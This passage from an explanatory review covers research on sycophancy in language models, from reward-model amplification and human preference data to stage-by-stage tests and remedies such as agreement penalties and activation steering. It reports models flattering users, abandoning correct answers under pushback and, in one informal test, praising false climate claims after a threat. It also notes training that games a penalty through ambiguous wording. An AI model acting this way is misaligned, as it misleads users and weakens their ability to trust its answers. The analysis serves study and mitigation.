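Weak training makes this model more sycophantic because agreeing answers score 1 on average and corrections only 0.3. Stronger training makes it less sycophantic because it concentrates the model's answers on the few excellent corrections. If the two groups exchanged scores, strong training would increase sycophancy even though corrections would score higher on average. A developer who checks only the average scores could therefore be wrong about whether training will increase or reduce sycophancy.

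Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference between the reward model's scores for two answers equals the log-odds that people choose one over the other. So, across pairs of one agreeing answer and one correction, the agreeing answer's average score advantage equals the average log-odds that people choose it over the correction. If this average is positive, the reward model has learned to favour agreement on that prompt, and weak training will amplify agreement.

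This average can be negative even when agreeing answers win most of their comparisons with corrections. If nine-tenths of agreeing answers win 60 per cent of these comparisons and the rest win 1 per cent, agreeing answers win 54 per cent overall. But their average log-odds of winning are −0.09, because the 1 per cent win rates lower the average more than the 60 per cent win rates raise it.

Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons and training that reaches the best policy. They also suggest that training has little agreement to amplify if a model already corrects the user nearly every time, but this depends on how strong the training is. A lower β means stronger training. If agreeing answers make up 1 per cent of responses before training and earn one point more reward than the others, their share rises to only 2.7 per cent with a β of 1, but to 99.6 per cent with a β of 0.1.

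### Tests on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged an earlier one. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 factual ones. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4 to 7 billion weights, then scored the answers. The factual answers had the higher average score on most prompts, but the agreeing answers did on roughly 30 to 40 per cent.

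The researchers next had a different model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on prompts where agreement had scored higher and reduced it on the others. Much of this result follows from the design, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and chose the answers. But it does show that the pattern carries over to answers from a model that played no part in the sorting. The researchers also found that a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the supervised model it started from, but they compared only one such pair.

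The scores may partly reflect a preference for encouragement rather than agreement. A model told to support the user probably writes more warmly than one told to check the facts, and the researchers didn't control for length or sentiment.

### How much people prefer agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues directly measured the preference for agreeable answers in three sets of human choices: Bai and colleagues' comparisons, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, for which annotators in five countries chose among four answers. The gap in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

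| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

People did choose the more agreeable answer more often, but ties were the most common result in every dataset. Much of the preference also concerned users who deserved agreement:

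| The user's claim | Bai and colleagues | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The last row is the most relevant to sycophancy, and its results differ between datasets. Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured answers that endorsed invalid moral claims, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred answers that resisted them. Raising the stakes of the conversation increased the gap from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but reduced it from 12.5 to 2.9 in Bai and colleagues' data. A general human taste for agreement wouldn't produce such different patterns. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the instructions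 and setting matter, since a voter on an open website may pick whatever they personally like, while an annotator in a study of values may think harder about what a good answer would be.

Another possible explanation is Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that the bias towards agreement is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may share the misconception in it. Chatbot Arena fits this conjecture, but Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers also judged replies in their own conversations, and the gap for invalid moral claims in their data was only 3.4 points. Nobody has tested the conjecture by having both prompt writers and strangers judge the same answers.

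Even if the agreement that annotators prefer is correct, a reward model might learn from it that agreement is good in general, and then reward agreement with users who are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but trained no model on the human choices, so their figures describe what annotators preferred, not what a model would learn from them.

### Agreement from rubrics and user profiles

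An AI judge can also reward agreement, even when no person chooses between answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. Claude Opus wrote two rubrics for each value, one emphasising it and one emphasising its opposite. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but Claude wrote in the social harmony rubric that the judge should reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

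The researchers then trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights on each rubric. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately 39.88 per cent of the time, against 36.93 per cent for the models trained on the opposite rubrics, a difference of 2.95 percentage points. All 20 pairs differed in the same direction, and the average difference grew steadily during training. The effect was still small. Training on a neutral rubric produced a rate of 37.89 per cent, so emphasising the values added only about 2 points. The researchers had also picked values that were likely to increase sycophancy. With 20 values chosen at random, some rubrics increased it and others reduced it.

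Information about the user had a larger effect, without any further training. The researchers gave 14 released models requests from invented users, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user. Placing the profile directly before the request raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average. Every model became more sycophantic, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o mini). A profile of somebody else made little difference, and a long conversation about mathematics, science and coding slightly reduced sycophancy. When such a conversation came between the user's own profile and the request, the increase was only 2.42 points.

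A profile triggers sycophancy in a model already prone to it, so it isn't an alternative to feedback as an explanation for the tendency itself. But it can make a rise in sycophancy harder to explain after an update that also changes the assistant's memory, as OpenAI's GPT-4o update did.

The models' rates of inappropriate agreement also varied widely before the researchers added any profile, from 0.18 to 47.88 per cent. The requests were synthetic and designed to provoke sycophancy, so these rates are not estimates for ordinary users, but they suggest that a developer's choices can leave a released assistant with almost no sycophancy or a great deal.

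### What models do before feedback training

If feedback created sycophancy, a *base model*, which has only been pretrained, should show none. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, using 13 saved versions of models from five families and following each family from the base model to the released one. They used multiple-choice questions so they could read the model's probability for each option directly.

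Their method separates two quantities that most studies combine. The first is how firmly the model holds its answer, measured by that answer's lead over the option the user will suggest:

lead = log P(model's own answer) − log P(suggested answer)

The second is the *push*, the amount by which the suggestion reduces this lead. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. With invented probabilities, a comparison might look like this:

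| | Base model | Released model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 60% | 95% |
| Probability of the suggested wrong answer | 20% | 1% |
| Lead | 1.1 | 4.6 |
| Push from "I think the answer is B" | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Result | Switches to B | Keeps its answer |

The suggestion moves the released model twice as far as the other model, but the released model would appear more resistant in a study that counted only changed answers.

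In the actual models, post-training (all the stages after pretraining) made the top answer's typical lead over the second-best option two to twenty times as large. This made the models firmer, but their accuracy barely changed on most of the tests. A larger lead also makes it harder for users to correct wrong answers.

Every base model already deferred to claims. The researchers varied who made the claim, from a professor to a stranger "who gets these things wrong almost every time", and compared how far each version moved the model. The order of the sources' effects was much the same in base models as in the released models built from them, with agreement in 196 of 200 checks. Part of this effect was mere repetition, since a sentence that mentioned an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of a professor's recommendation. Post-training greatly increased the extra weight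 given to the professor and to the user's own opinion in three families, but left both roughly unchanged in the family based on Llama 3.1.

The pattern was different for capitulation, which the researchers tested by replying, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," after the model had answered correctly. The base models mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained version gave up more correct answers than its base model, at every level of firmness. The released models gave up more than half of their loosely held answers and, depending on the model, 6 to 52 per cent of their firmest ones.

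Naming a wrong alternative had an even stronger effect. When "I think the answer is B" came with the question, models with post-training followed it on 12 to 52 per cent of questions they would otherwise have got right. When the same sentence came as a reply to their answer, they followed it on 61 to 100 per cent. Most models gave up confident answers almost as readily as uncertain ones. Yao and colleagues take this as a sign of compliance, since a model that treated the reply as evidence would resist more when it was more confident. Qwen2.5 was an exception, as its released version gave up only about a quarter of its most confident answers.

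These results still don't show that human preferences cause capitulation. In the Tülu 3 family, capitulation was highest after supervised fine-tuning, which comes before any training on comparisons, and preference training then reduced it. In the OLMo 2 family, capitulation increased at every stage. Yao and colleagues can't tell which part of each developer's process was responsible. They also recorded only one-letter answers from models that had no chance to reason first, and most of the models had 7 or 8 billion weights.

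### Why earlier studies disagreed

Some of the older disagreement disappears when deference is distinguished from capitulation. Yao and colleagues cite 2022 work by Perez and others, which found that large pretrained models already agreed with opinions that users stated, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback neither added to this nor removed it. Wei and others reported in 2023 that large base versions of Google's PaLM model were sycophantic too. Both groups put the user's opinion in the prompt, so they were measuring deference. Researchers who objected to a model's answer in conversation were measuring capitulation, which is mostly absent from base models and appears after post-training.

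This distinction doesn't explain a result from OpenAI's models. In 2023 a researcher writing as nostalgebraist reran one of Perez's tests, on opinions about language research, and found little or no sycophancy in OpenAI's base models. Only the later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user. The test was the same, so the difference can't come from measuring another kind of sycophancy. Firmness might explain it, because two base models could give a user's opinion the same weight but change their answers at different rates if one held its answers more firmly. But Yao and colleagues tested neither those models nor questions of opinion, so this is only a possible explanation.

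A newer conflict is harder to resolve. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested base and released models from five families, including four of the same base models that Yao and colleagues used. They added misleading cues to questions, such as a suggested answer, wrong worked examples or a false record of what the assistant had said earlier, and counted the correct answers that changed to match the cue. The base version of Llama 3.1 made 11 such changes and the released version about 5,950. In four of the five families, the base model's count was less than 4 per cent of the released model's. Qwen2.5 was again the exception, as its base model made more changes than its released one.

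How firmly models hold their answers can't explain why these findings conflict. Base models hold their answers less firmly, so they should switch more often, and in Yao and colleagues' single-message tests they did switch more often than the released versions. This conflicts with Gupta and colleagues' results for the same base models. One reason may be that Gupta and colleagues compared counts rather than rates, and a model that gets fewer questions right without the cue has fewer correct answers to lose. The two groups also worded their prompts differently, and only one of Gupta and colleagues' seven cues was an explicit suggestion from the user.

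Gupta and colleagues examined the networks' internal activity, and their results partly support both sides. In most base models, activity specific to the cues was weak, and it was several times stronger after post-training. In the base models, this activity was clearest for the user's suggested answer, the cue most like the claims that Yao and colleagues tested. Qwen2.5's developers used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it. The base model may have picked up an assistant's habits that way, though Gupta and colleagues couldn't test this.

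### Can a weak preference produce strong behaviour?

The gaps that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found are modest, but training can magnify a small majority, as the earlier section on comparisons showed. Excluding ties, people in Bai and colleagues' data chose the more agreeable answer 59 per cent of the time. If a reward model learned exactly this preference, and the reference model was equally likely to agree or correct, the best policy with a β of 0.1 would agree 97 per cent of the time. Under the same assumptions, the figure of about 52.5 per cent in Community Alignment would become 73 per cent.

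This calculation assumes that the answers differ only in whether they agree with the user, and its averages include many users who were right. A good correction can also gain points for being true and well explained. If people favour the correction even slightly when the user is wrong, training magnifies that preference instead of one for agreement. A small average gap therefore doesn't show that human preferences are harmless. Their effect depends more on which answer people favour when the user is wrong.

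*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports strong sycophancy after training on data with no visible preference for it. When challenged in one of 11 ways, 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3 dropped a correct answer 12 per cent of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32 per cent of the time after direct preference optimisation. Yet only 11 of the some 260,000 pairs in the preference data involved a user correcting a fact, and the model did not give up a correct answer in any of them.

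The cause seems to be which models wrote the answers. In half of the pairs, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights wrote every preferred answer and one with 0.6 billion wrote every rejected answer. The larger model was 22.5 times as likely as the smaller one to capitulate when the researchers challenged it. Direct preference optimisation rewards whatever distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones, so it can make the trained model more like the larger model and less like the smaller one, even in ways that can't be seen in any single pair.

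*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* supports this with an experiment that changed only the labels. Training on the Qwen pairs in their original order produced a capitulation rate of 35 per cent. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers reduced it to 0.6 per cent. Across 15 pairs of writers, the ratio of the two writers' capitulation rates accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the trained model. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone gave less than half the increase, so the contrast with the rejected answers mattered. Removing up to 60,000 suspect examples had little effect, which suggests that the signal was spread thinly across the data.

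The researchers repeated part of the test on Tülu 3. Its original preference training had slightly reduced capitulation, as Yao and colleagues also found. When the researchers kept the prompts but had the two Qwen models write the answers, capitulation more than doubled. Preference training can therefore either increase or reduce capitulation in the same starting model.

The experiment is among the best evidence that preference training can cause capitulation. But it doesn't support the common explanation that models learn to capitulate because people like being agreed with, since the developers had ranked nearly all the pairs with a rule of thumb or a GPT model.

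### Which causal claims survive

Sycophancy has sources other than human feedback. Yao and colleagues found a tendency toward deference in every base model they tested. Even if Gupta and colleagues are right that base models seldom act on this tendency, supervised fine-tuning and AI-written preferences are also sources of deference. Post-training is clearly involved in capitulation, but the Tülu 3 results show that capitulation can increase before training uses any comparison of answers, and that preference training can partly undo the increase.

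A conditional claim is much better supported: if a reward scores agreement above correction when the user is wrong, training on it will tend to produce more agreement. This follows mathematically when training comes close to the optimal policy, and Williams and colleagues observed it when simulated users approved of agreement with their political views. Votes on invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena suggest that human judgements can supply such a reward. They don't always do so, and how much they contribute to sycophancy in any released assistant is unknown.

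The evidence is weakest for unearned praise. Sharma and colleagues found that biased praise increased during Claude 2's training, but they had no comparison model trained without the human judgements. The missing experiment is to train copies of one model on the same human comparisons, except that for some copies the choices that favoured flattery or endorsed a user's error are reversed. Researchers could then test separately for deference, capitulation and praise.

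## What reduces sycophancy, and at what cost?

Developers can try to reduce sycophancy without knowing which stage of training produced it. They can change the trainers' judgements, the data, the reward or the finished model. Each of these changes can also do harm, for instance by making the model contradict users who are right. To tell whether a change works, developers need to measure sycophancy, and existing measures differ greatly.

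### How sycophantic are models in late 2026?

Developers publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but adds a caveat about "wet blanket" responses, which seems to refer to the opposite fault of dampening users' enthusiasm. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 on a group of tests that includes user wellbeing. User wellbeing is broader than sycophancy, since a model could treat distressed users well and still praise weak drafts.

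Independent tests have produced very different results. In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on messages written to provoke inappropriate agreement, and found rates from almost zero to nearly half. A German test was more reassuring. According to БНТ Новини's *Когато изкуственият интелект се съгласява с нас дори когато грешим*, a Bulgarian version of a German article from November 2026, researchers in Würzburg wrote 192 questions in which someone describes their own manipulative, selfish or reckless behaviour, justifies it and asks whether it is all right. The chatbots challenged the behaviour in about nine cases out of ten, but agreed more readily in grey areas, such as white lies to a partner. The models were at least a year old, so the test doesn't show how the newest ones behave. According to the same article, Google's latest Gemini model scored lower in Google's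 own tests than the level the company treats as a sign of good balance.

The better result of nine challenges in ten isn't evidence of progress since the *Science* study earlier in the year, in which models endorsed harmful acts 47 per cent of the time, because the two studies used different models and questions. The choice of users alone can change a score. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2 per cent of users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0 per cent of those who seemed open to it.

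Tests of sycophancy also measure different things. Yao and colleagues describe two benchmarks from 2025. ELEPHANT measures how much a model protects the user's self-image, and found that models did so 45 percentage points more than people. SYCON Bench measures how many turns of pressure a model withstands before it changes its position, and how often it changes. A model could do well on one and badly on the other. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) argues that pass-or-fail scores hide differences of degree, and instead rates 8,830 answers from three generations of Gemini on five-point scales.

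Many of these measures would also miss overcorrection. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test, an answer that firmly challenges a valid claim doesn't count as inappropriate agreement, so a model that contradicted every user would get a perfect score.

### Better judgements from trainers

Bai and colleagues didn't expect their crowdworkers to check many facts, so asking trainers to look claims up is an obvious first step. The benefit depends on how many trainers change their minds. In the Great Wall example, suppose 27 per cent of trainers choose answer B, which corrects the claim about the Moon, over answer A, which repeats it. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability and β is 0.1, the best policy almost never gives B. If the trainers' share rises to 45 per cent, B's probability is still only 12 per cent, but at 55 per cent it is 88 per cent, because training exaggerates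 the majority's preference.

Checking claims takes time, so the same budget buys fewer comparisons. Checking also corrects only trainers' mistakes about the facts. A trainer who knows the claim is false but dislikes seeing a user contradicted will still choose the response that agrees with the user.

Developers could choose different trainers instead. If people favour agreement because they share the misconception in their own prompts, as Shapira and colleagues conjecture, then people who didn't write the prompts should judge the answers, although they know less about what the user wanted. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest more representative groups of annotators. Their best evidence is Community Alignment, a dataset in which annotators from five countries picked an answer that was more agreeable than all three others only 5.3 per cent of the time. But its prompts and answers also differed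 from those in the other datasets, and ties were common, so the choice of people may not explain the result.

A third option is to help trainers find errors. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (OpenAI, 2022) reports that people who read a model's critiques of a summary found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. The study wasn't about sycophancy, and a critic model that treated the story about the Moon as true wouldn't help with answer A.

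Developers can also ask users which answer they prefer after they have seen the consequences. (This *hindsight feedback* comes from a person, not from the hindsight policy described earlier.) Someone who liked answer A might change their mind after an astronomer in the audience objected. If 73 per cent of trainers initially prefer A, about a third of that group would have to learn of the error and switch to B before B had a majority.

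Waiting for the real consequences of a model's advice is slow, so Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated them in *RLHS*. Evaluators saw a plausible outcome of the advice before judging it. In simulated shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice, models trained on these judgments served users better than models trained on immediate judgments. The method helps only when the outcome reveals the mistake in the advice.

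### Changing the balance of the data

Even if each judgement is sound, the collection may contain far more users who deserved agreement than users who needed correcting. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose sorting comparisons by whether the user's claim was valid, what it was about and how open the user seemed to disagreement. The developer would then reweight each group so that training doesn't reward agreement where correction is due. They didn't train a model this way.

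By the study's own figures, giving more weight to comparisons about invalid moral claims would favour correction in Community Alignment, but would make a model trained on Chatbot Arena more sycophantic, because voters there preferred agreement in such cases. The developer would have to collect new judgements on those comparisons before giving them more weight.

Deleting suspicious examples barely reduced capitulation in the OLMo 3 experiments. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers worked far better, but it also trained the model to prefer answers from a much weaker model, which would probably make its other answers worse.

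Adding new examples avoids some of these problems. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, by Wei and others, describes an early attempt from 2023. The researchers took claims known to be true or false and attached an invented user's opinion to each. The correct response depended only on the claim, and the opinions were unrelated to the truth, so the model gained nothing from always agreeing or always disagreeing. They left out claims that the model couldn't judge without the opinion, since training on those might have taught it to guess. Fine-tuning reduced sycophancy on prompts the models hadn't seen, without harming their results on general tests. The models were versions of PaLM, which Google has since replaced, and the claims had short, definite answers, unlike most requests for personal advice.

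### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose changing the reward while keeping the data the same. Among the policies that agree with a mistaken user no more often than the reference model does, they look for the one with the smallest KL divergence from the best policy under ordinary feedback training. This is meant to preserve as much as possible of what the model learns from that training.

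They prove that there is exactly one such policy, and that ordinary training leads to it if the developer subtracts a penalty, λ, from the score of every answer that agrees with the mistaken user:

λ = max(0, β log(m₁ / m₀))

As before, m₁ is the average of exp(r / β) among agreeing answers, and m₀ is the average among corrections. Ordinary training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁ / m₀. The penalty divides them by exp(λ / β), and this value of λ makes the two effects cancel. If m₁ is smaller than m₀, training already reduces agreement, so the penalty is zero and the reduction remains.

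Suppose the model can answer the Great Wall request in four ways, β is 0.5, and the scores come from trainers who tend to believe the story about the Moon:

| Answer | Score | Reference model | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the claim | 1.0 | 50% | 36% | 30% |
| Repeats the claim and praises the user | 1.5 | 30% | 59% | 50% |
| Says only "That's a myth" | 0.0 | 15% | 1% | 6% |
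| Corrects the claim and supplies a true sentence | 1.0 | 5% | 4% | 14% |

Ordinary training raises the total for the two agreeing answers from 80 to 95 per cent, and a penalty of 0.77 brings it back to 80. The trainers' other preferences still have an effect, so the helpful correction becomes almost three times as likely as it was in the reference model, while the curt one becomes less likely. The flattering falsehood also rises, from 30 to 50 per cent, because the penalty is the same for both agreeing answers and does nothing to reduce unearned praise.

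The model still gives a false answer four times out of five. The penalty stops training from making the model more deferential, but it doesn't correct deference already present in the reference model. Reducing agreement to 10 per cent in this example would take a penalty of about 2.6.

A larger penalty for agreeing does more damage when the developer applies it by mistake, because the model contradicts users who are right more often. Suppose a user says, correctly, that water boils at a lower temperature up a mountain. Without a penalty, the model would agree 90 per cent of the time, and the reward otherwise scores all the answers equally. If the system wrongly marks the claim as false, a penalty of 0.77 lowers agreement to 66 per cent, and a penalty of 2.6 lowers it to about 5 per cent.

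The method therefore requires identifying which claims are false and which answers endorse them. Shapira and colleagues suggest that agreement could be detected with an AI judge, a small trained model or a reading of the network's internal activity. They warn that users often imply their views and that neutrality is hard to tell from mild endorsement, so training could favor answers that exploit this ambiguity. An answer such as "Many people describe the wall as visible from the Moon" might escape the penalty and still mislead the user.

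Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computing and might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts with a false premise. This penalty limits agreement only on average, so agreement could still rise on some prompts. In a 2024 experiment they cite, Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward and using the result to choose the best of several answers. Shapira and colleagues haven't trained a model with their penalty, so nobody yet knows whether it preserves more helpfulness than a cruder one.

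### Changing a finished model

Once training is over, the easiest remedy is a written instruction, such as the system prompt that OpenAI changed to curb GPT-4o's flattery, but instructions don't always work. El Dia's *Algunas inteligencias artificiales cometen errores para satisfacer al usuario*, a Spanish-language news article, describes a 2026 study in which models deferred more to a claim beginning "I believe" than to the same claim attributed to someone else. The article suggests that asking a model not to be sycophantic may fail if the internal process that favours agreement is still active. Users could try presenting their own opinions as somebody else's, which takes no extra effort.

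Developers can also intervene in that internal process. As a language model reads a text, each layer of the network produces long lists of numbers, called *activations*. Researchers can compare the activations for sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers to find a direction, *v*, in which they tend to differ. *Activation steering* then shifts the activations, *h*, the other way while the model is answering:

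h′ = h − αv

The number α sets the strength of the change. The weights stay the same, so a developer can adjust the effect or switch it off.

Both remedies can make a model less likely to learn from what it reads. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares how often models adopt a position endorsed by the user with how often they adopt one endorsed by a source described as reliable. The two rates rose and fell together across models, with and without remedies, and the correlation among open-weight models was 0.90. The instructions in the test mentioned only the user, so they gave the models no reason to distrust other sources. A model that resists a user's claim about the Moon may therefore also give less weight to an encyclopaedia entry that the user pastes into the chat.

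*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about users who offer real evidence. It describes attempts to stop models from yielding to unsupported objections without making them reject good ones. Some settings achieved this, but the benefit was modest and depended on the model.

A stored user profile can make a model more sycophantic, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding or rewriting it when a request calls for factual correction. At most, this would undo the increase in sycophancy that the profile caused, which was tiny for some models. The answer would also be less personal, and sometimes worse, since the profile might mention an allergy that matters to the request.

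### Why a remedy for deference may not prevent capitulation

In Wei and others' examples, the user's opinion came with the question. A model trained on such examples might nearly always give answer B to the Great Wall request, but its training included no cases where the user objects to an answer the model has already given, for example by replying, "I don't think that's right."

Making the model more confident could have the same uneven effect. When a model prefers its answer to the alternatives by a wider margin, a suggestion in the question is less likely to change that answer, but Yao and colleagues found that a wider margin gave most models little protection once the user had objected.

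A developer could add training conversations in which users object to correct answers, but if every objection were mistaken, the model could learn never to change its answer. *Room to Reconsider* found that when models had too little space to finish reasoning, capitulation and self-correction behaved like a single tendency to change the answer, and suppressing one suppressed the other. When models had enough space, the two separated, and self-correction became the larger effect. Longer reasoning may therefore reduce sycophancy by itself, but it takes more computation and makes users wait longer.

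The overall effect of an objection also depends on how often the first answer was right. Suppose a model abandons 10 per cent of its correct answers when challenged and fixes 30 per cent of its wrong ones. If 80 of its 100 first answers were correct, it loses 8 correct answers and gains 6. If only 60 were correct, it loses 6 and gains 12. The same model can therefore look sycophantic if the test questions are easy but open-minded if they are hard, so researchers need to report both how often it abandons correct answers and how often it fixes wrong ones.

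A model can also flatter users while keeping to the facts. In TechRadar's *I tried lying to ChatGPT and Gemini, claiming to be an expert*, a journalist argued with free chatbots about climate change, using false claims and an invented study. ChatGPT largely kept to the scientific consensus, but when he threatened to delete his account, it apologised for being "too defensive" and told him his arguments had merit. This was one person's informal test, but a benchmark that counted only changed answers would not have recorded the apology.

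Researchers have found signs of this separation inside models. Clubic's *« Tu as raison »* describes a study, presented in October 2026, that identified distinct internal patterns for flattery, sycophantic agreement and justified agreement. The researchers could strengthen or weaken each with little effect on the other two. Reducing flattery may therefore not reduce sycophantic agreement. Developers may also be able to reduce sycophancy without making models reject users who are right, although accepting a correct claim isn't quite the same as weighing new evidence.

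### Tests that can stop a release

A release test can keep a sycophantic version of a model from reaching users, but it doesn't make the model less sycophantic. Before April 2025, OpenAI's release tests didn't cover sycophancy, and the company used its tests for hallucination (invented information) and deception mostly to track progress rather than to block a launch.

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests and treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to stop a release. It committed to doing so based on imperfect measurements or testers' impressions, even when trials with users looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early and publish each update's known limitations. One drawback is that a vague impression may delay a good model.

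Anthropic tested its own and OpenAI's models in the early summer of 2025 and was somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy in every model except OpenAI's o3. OpenAI's next generation did better on at least one measure. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a third-party leaderboard on which lower scores are better, gives GPT-4o 14.5, the main GPT-5 model 5.2 and its reasoning version 4. The scores don't show how much of the improvement came from the new release process, because the models differed in many other ways.

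A release test that counts only inappropriate agreement can encourage overcorrection. To prevent this, a developer could also set limits on how often the model disputes valid claims and how often it refuses justified corrections.

Even a model that passes all three may disappoint users. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many people complained that the new model felt cold, and the company restored the old one for paying customers within days. The complaints don't show whether users missed GPT-4o's warmth, its familiar style or its flattery. OpenAI's commitment covers a model that users like but testers distrust, so it doesn't settle what to do with a more honest model that users like less.
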